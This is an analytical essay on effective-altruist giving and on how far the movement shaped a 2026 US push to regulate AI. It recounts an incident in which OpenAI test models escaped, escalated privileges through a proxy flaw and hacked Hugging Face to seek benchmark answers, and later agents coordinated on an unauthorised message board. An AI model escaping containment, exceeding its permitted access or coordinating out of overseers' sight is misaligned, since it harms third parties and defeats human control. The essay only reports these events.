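The advice would be wrong if the new money never came and existing donors cut back. If the other donors gave $1 million this year and only $500,000 next year, the same $100,000 would add 20% to next year's budget, so the donor should have waited. Assuming these are the only two possible futures and a given percentage increase does equal good in either year, giving early is better only if the donor thinks the chance of the $10 million arriving is nearly 60% or higher.

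Kaufman admits that Anthropic could fail, its listing could take a long time, or its employees could prefer other causes. The listing came about seven months before the date forecast on the prediction market he cited. Employees could still prefer other causes, and that risk matters most to charities that AI donors are unlikely to support. A local homeless shelter, for example, has no reason to expect ten times as much money next year.

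Kaufman's argument also gets weaker as larger donors follow it. If a big funder moves $4 million of the $10 million forward, the charity will have $5 million this year and $6 million next year. The extra $100,000 then adds 2% now or 1.7% later, a difference that hardly justifies drawing on savings. Coefficient has done something similar for GiveWell, though it still thinks donors should give now, because GiveWell and the charities it funds need to grow. Small donors who want to give early will probably do more good by giving to promising charities that the big funders have not yet reached.

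### Whether AI safety should come first

People who would fund AI safety before other causes argue that if AI could become dangerous within a few years, safety research has to happen before then, while malaria charities will still need donors afterwards. They also argue that an AI catastrophe would kill the children saved by malaria bed nets, and that safe AI might make poor countries rich enough to need less aid.

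The case for AI safety can be made without counting trillions of future people. Spending $100 million on health at $5,000 a life saves 20,000 people. With about 8 billion people alive, spending the same sum on AI safety would match that if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 2.5 in a million (20,000 ÷ 8 billion). At $15,000 a life, a reduction of less than one in a million would be enough, so AI safety compares better as health programmes get more expensive. A donor who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would have to believe that $100 million removes one four-thousandth of that risk for AI safety to match health programmes at $5,000 a life.

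Nobody can measure how much a grant reduces the risk from AI, and the grant could achieve nothing or even speed up AI development. AI safety funding also has diminishing returns, which may set in sooner because the field is small.

Waiting also has a downside, because any wealth AI creates by 2035 would come too late for a child who dies of malaria in 2027. More than four million young children die in low- and middle-income countries every year, and GiveWell calculates that seven-eighths of them would live if death rates there matched those in rich countries.

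The main argument for funding animal welfare is that it receives so little money. In *The AI Windfall*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, Bollard notes that about 80% of farmed vertebrates live in Asia, while the movement to protect them has been mostly American and European. Networks such as the Open Wing Alliance, which unites over 80 groups in more than 70 countries, could therefore spend new money in places that few donors have funded. Whether this does more good than saving children depends on how much a hen's suffering counts.

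AI safety has the best claim on the next few hundred million dollars and on skilled staff's time, because its opportunities may not last. The case for giving it most of the promised money is much weaker, because the field could not spend that much well. The middle estimate of the movement's share was $4.7 billion a year. If $1.8 billion of that went to work on catastrophic risks, three times what such work received in 2025, the remaining $2.9 billion would be more than the network moved for all causes that year. Donors who care only about AI would probably keep that money invested until more safety projects appeared, while donors who compare causes as effective altruists do would have good reason to spend much of it on malaria and farm animals in the meantime.

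## How much of the push to slow or regulate AI the movement explains

Some of the money for AI safety pays people to lobby, testify and organise. In the summer of 2026, politicians and company heads began calling for measures that these people had wanted for years, and critics concluded that effective altruists had arranged it. If the critics are right, a small movement has a great deal of political power. But OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, which might have caused much the same alarm without the movement's efforts.

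### From the hack to the resignation

- *21 July.* OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*.
- *23 July.* Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would make leading developers keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the government order a shutdown, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
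- *28 July.* Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the number of signatures at launch, and the total later reached about 1,300.
- *8 September.* Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that he was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

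OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The models used an unknown flaw in a proxy server, gained extra permissions until they reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers. The AI safety movement did not have to expose the attack, because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face had reported it to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

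The letter was milder than much of the coverage suggested. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. As TheZvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wanted preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The letter doesn't mention the hack. The signers said they worry that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast to understand or control.

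### Evidence that the movement drove the response

Groups with money from the movement's donors took part in almost every stage of the response. Five advocacy groups endorsed the Kill Switch Act in Lieu's announcement. Lieu also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $1.635 million for the institute in 2025. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, lists that sum along with $516,000 for Encode AI, which helped organise the letter, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose head was among the first to share Coxon's post.

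People also moved between funders, labs and evaluators. Page Hedley, a former director at Longview Philanthropy, helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, the letter's other organiser. Ajeya Cotra worked at Coefficient Giving before joining METR, where she helped write an investigation of the hack. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August.

The field also supplied many of the experts. Three of the five witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI came from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project, according to TheZvi. An observer he quotes said most senators understood terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems). Campos and Schiff credit two early institutes, Yudkowsky's in California and Nick Bostrom's in Oxford, with lasting influence on such ideas in research and policy.

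The clearest example of personal influence is Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to TheZvi, Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. When OpenAI disclosed the hack, Casar quickly called for mandatory independent safety testing. The book came from the rationalists, though Open Philanthropy had funded Yudkowsky's institute.

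All of this is normal in politics. Environmental groups also fund research, train experts and have proposals ready when an oil tanker sinks. But the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" in which effective altruists used the hack, the letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

### Checking the Stanford Review's links

The Decoder also links Guidelight and Encode to the letter, and a sympathiser congratulates both in the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Hedley has a long connection to the movement, with an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015, a talk at an EA Global conference in 2016 and the job at Longview.

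Several other links are weaker than they look. The Review notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley didn't join Longview until 2024. It connects Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute promotes technological progress, so he is unlikely to have learned to oppose it there. The Review leaves out that Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation of how they could reach people in the labs. It also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. He co-founded it, but its president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

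The Review treats the 91-page investigation of the hack by METR and Redwood Research as technical support for the letter. But the investigation came out on 26 August, four weeks after the letter and almost five weeks after the bills, so it can have influenced only what came later.

The FRONTIER Act began before the hack. It is one part of a draft released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), is dated 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The Kill Switch Act responded more directly to the hack, which Lieu cited as a reason for it. But his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill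 unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Politico reports that the Kill Switch Act set a revenue threshold of $500 million and fines of up to $20 million a day. Lawmakers rarely work out such details in two days, so they had probably started earlier.

The Review adds that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign and second among Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings normally combine donations from employees and company political committees. The two men were sponsoring what Politico calls very different plans, so donors who supported both are more likely to have wanted both men to listen to them than to have dictated either bill.

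The movement cannot account for most of the letter's 1,300 signers. Even if all of the roughly 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have taken the 10% Pledge had signed, they would have made up less than 5% of the total. Some signers surely sympathise with the movement without having pledged, and the pledgers included two prominent figures, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. But the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

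### What a shared funder or a forum account can prove

When two groups share a funder, that donor thought well of both. Both may also be larger because of that donor, which is a kind of influence. But shared funding doesn't show that the donor asked for a particular letter or post. A grant made for that purpose shortly beforehand would be much better evidence of such a request than general support from years earlier.

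Speaking at an effective altruism conference is weak evidence that someone belongs to the movement. Having an account on its forum is even weaker evidence, since anyone can open one and some of the movement's harshest critics post there. The Review also mentions whom the founder of Redwood Research used to date, which has no bearing on whether Redwood's investigation was accurate.

Anyone who looks for links in a small field will find them. Suppose a reporter can trace ten past jobs, donors, talks and accounts for each person who works on AI safety, and each of the ten has an independent one-in-five chance of some tie to effective altruism. With these invented numbers, the reporter will find at least one tie for 89% of people (1 − 0.8^10), even if none of them is coordinating with anyone. If everyone who is coordinating has a tie, finding one should raise the reporter's estimate that a person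 is coordinating only slightly, for example from 30% to 32%.

One could even use this method to implicate the Review in a plot to slow AI, though that conclusion would be implausible. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987, and Campos and Schiff describe him as a former lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

Coordination leaves other traces, such as drafts that passed between groups, identical wording, payments for a specific action, or people who acted on news before it was public. Open disagreement is evidence against coordination, because a single plan would probably have produced fewer public quarrels. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the Kill Switch Act but, on the same day, published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Soares dismissed the employees' letter as too little, too late. Campos and Schiff cite a complaint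 that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but people who have read the same books will often react alike without consulting each other.

### Who knew about Coxon's resignation

The case for coordination is strongest with Coxon's resignation. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. Within 15 minutes of that post, the well-known advocates Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had shared it. The 14th person to share it worked at Coefficient Giving, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026).

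Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. The advocates could have found his post through the Journal's article, but some of them probably knew beforehand. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon has said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. That is hard to reconcile with his answer of "Not at all" when Bret Baier asked him on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward.

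Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks fears about AI are overblown, goes much further than alleging help with publicity and claims that the resignation was planned. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon belonged to the movement first and entered the labs to change them from inside. He cites a scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2022, though he admits that the records that would confirm the figure no longer seem to be public.

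Coxon's career doesn't fit that story well. He worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, for about three years at OpenAI. A friend told him this could be dangerous and tried to move him to other work, but he stayed. Colleagues didn't know him as especially vocal about safety. But he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and he says it helped shape his view of the world. The movement's ideas may have influenced him for years without anyone in it planning his exit.

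The early shares also can't account for most of his audience. The Review counts 175 million views of the thread and reposts by 27 members of Congress. A few advocates can get a post noticed but can't make that many people care about it. Amuse on X, which argues that there was coordination, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

### A student campaign with no named donors

Irreplaceable, a campaign to pause AI and put it under public control, launched on 28 August. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign was recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October and offering organisers $2,000 a week. Its staff include veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org.

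The Irreplaceable campaign has a well-supported link to AI safety. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said the campaign originated there. Its website names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors, so Protos's description of it as linked to effective altruism depends on its staff and origins.

Irreplaceable wouldn't need a billionaire to pay its known wages. Each organiser was to cover about a dozen campuses, so nine could cover 100 for $18,000 a week. The campaign has other costs, including a programme for online creators, but a few moderately rich people of almost any politics could pay for it. American non-profits can usually keep donors' names out of their public tax returns, so the campaign's funding will probably have to be disclosed by the campaign itself or in a funder's own list of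 grants. Whoever funds it, the campaign started too late to explain the bills or the letter.

### Company heads and investigators

The hack alarmed people who did not need the movement to tell them about it. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said companies might have to pace AI development. Hassabis had called for an international standards body, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

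Company heads have their own reasons to want common rules. Fortune (2026) explains that a lab that slows down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral authority to hold everyone to the same limits. Astral Codex Ten gives a 30% chance to the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the employees' letter and used the safety groups as figureheads. If that theory is right, the labs influenced the safety groups, the reverse of what the Review alleges.

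Regulators reacted as well. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI over hacking incidents, even though it is part of an administration that was attacking effective altruism. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, state legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged the labs to agree on a way to pace development, citing new reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

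### What voters thought before and after

Most Americans favoured AI regulation before the hack. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) report polls from the spring. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its survey two days before OpenAI's disclosure, according to the centre's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). For September, *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) details Politico's poll, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers similar questions.

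| Date (2026) | Poll | Question, paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 28 May | Fox News, registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg, adults | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
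| 13–15 September | Politico, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 13–15 September | Politico, same sample | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac, adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
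| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac, same sample | What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Politico's widely quoted 63% adds up everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Only 37% called it significant or almost certain. The option to pause also included the claim that AI was already good enough, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, so it may have attracted people who simply see no need for better chatbots. About half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% called such warnings marketing. (The polling firm, Public First of London, is not the American political group that Anthropic funds.)

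The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, whereas Politico's respondents could choose a moderate risk, so these polls can't show that fear of extinction doubled over the summer. Comparing answers to the same question over time is more reliable. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in March.

In June, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The pollster David Shor, whom TheZvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week in September as in the whole previous year. Even then, it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Although most voters favoured regulation, they had other priorities, which leaves organised groups a lot of room to decide what Congress considers.

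Nolan and Forlini suggest that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cite the 63% figure from Politico's poll. But the poll ended on 15 September, just as the attacks were starting, so it can't measure their effect.

People also distrust AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats told the Associated Press they were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, and that around 60% of respondents supported limits on new data centres. It also describes a Washington forum on AI headlined by Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, where Sanders complained that a handful of the richest people make the decisions about AI, a complaint many critics also make about effective altruism.

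### What would probably have happened without the movement

Estimating the movement's effect requires choosing a counterfactual. If effective altruism had been absent since 2010, Anthropic might not exist, and nobody can say how AI would have developed. It is easier to imagine a world with the same labs and models in July 2026, but where the movement had never paid for advocates, evaluators or training programmes.

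Without effective altruism, OpenAI's models would still have hacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face would still have announced it. Congress would very probably have considered audits and incident reports, since two members had a draft ready and voters wanted rules. The bills might have been vaguer, with fewer experts to advise on them. It is less certain that Congress would have considered letting the government order a shutdown, because several of the groups behind the Kill Switch Act depend on donors who fear losing control of AI.

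Without the movement, the letter probably wouldn't have appeared within a week of the disclosure, because someone had to write a text that employees of rival companies could accept and collect more than 1,100 names. Altman and Hassabis might have made similar suggestions anyway, but the idea of building tools for an international slowdown would have taken longer to reach Washington. Coxon might still have resigned, but perhaps fewer people would have noticed at first.

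On this reading, the movement strongly influenced who spoke and what they proposed, but had much less influence on whether there was a push for regulation at all. It had also changed little in law by September, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee.

Four kinds of records could show whether this is right:

- *Dated drafts of the two bills.* If an advocacy group wrote most of the Kill Switch Act before 21 July, the movement mattered more than the hack. If Lieu's staff wrote it afterwards and then asked for endorsements, it mattered less.
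- *The letter's sign-up records.* If Guidelight and Encode began collecting names before the disclosure, the hack only helped a campaign that already existed. Messages from company executives could also test the theory that the labs were behind it.
- *Coxon's messages from before 8 September.* These would show whether he asked for help after deciding to leave, as he says, or whether someone suggested the plan to him.
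- *Grant agreements.* Money for a specific letter, bill or publicity campaign would support the Review's account far better than general funding does.

Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the drafts may never become public. Public lobbying reports list the bills each group worked on, but they don't include what the group wrote. Guidelight and Encode could answer the question about the letter by publishing the date they asked for the first signature.
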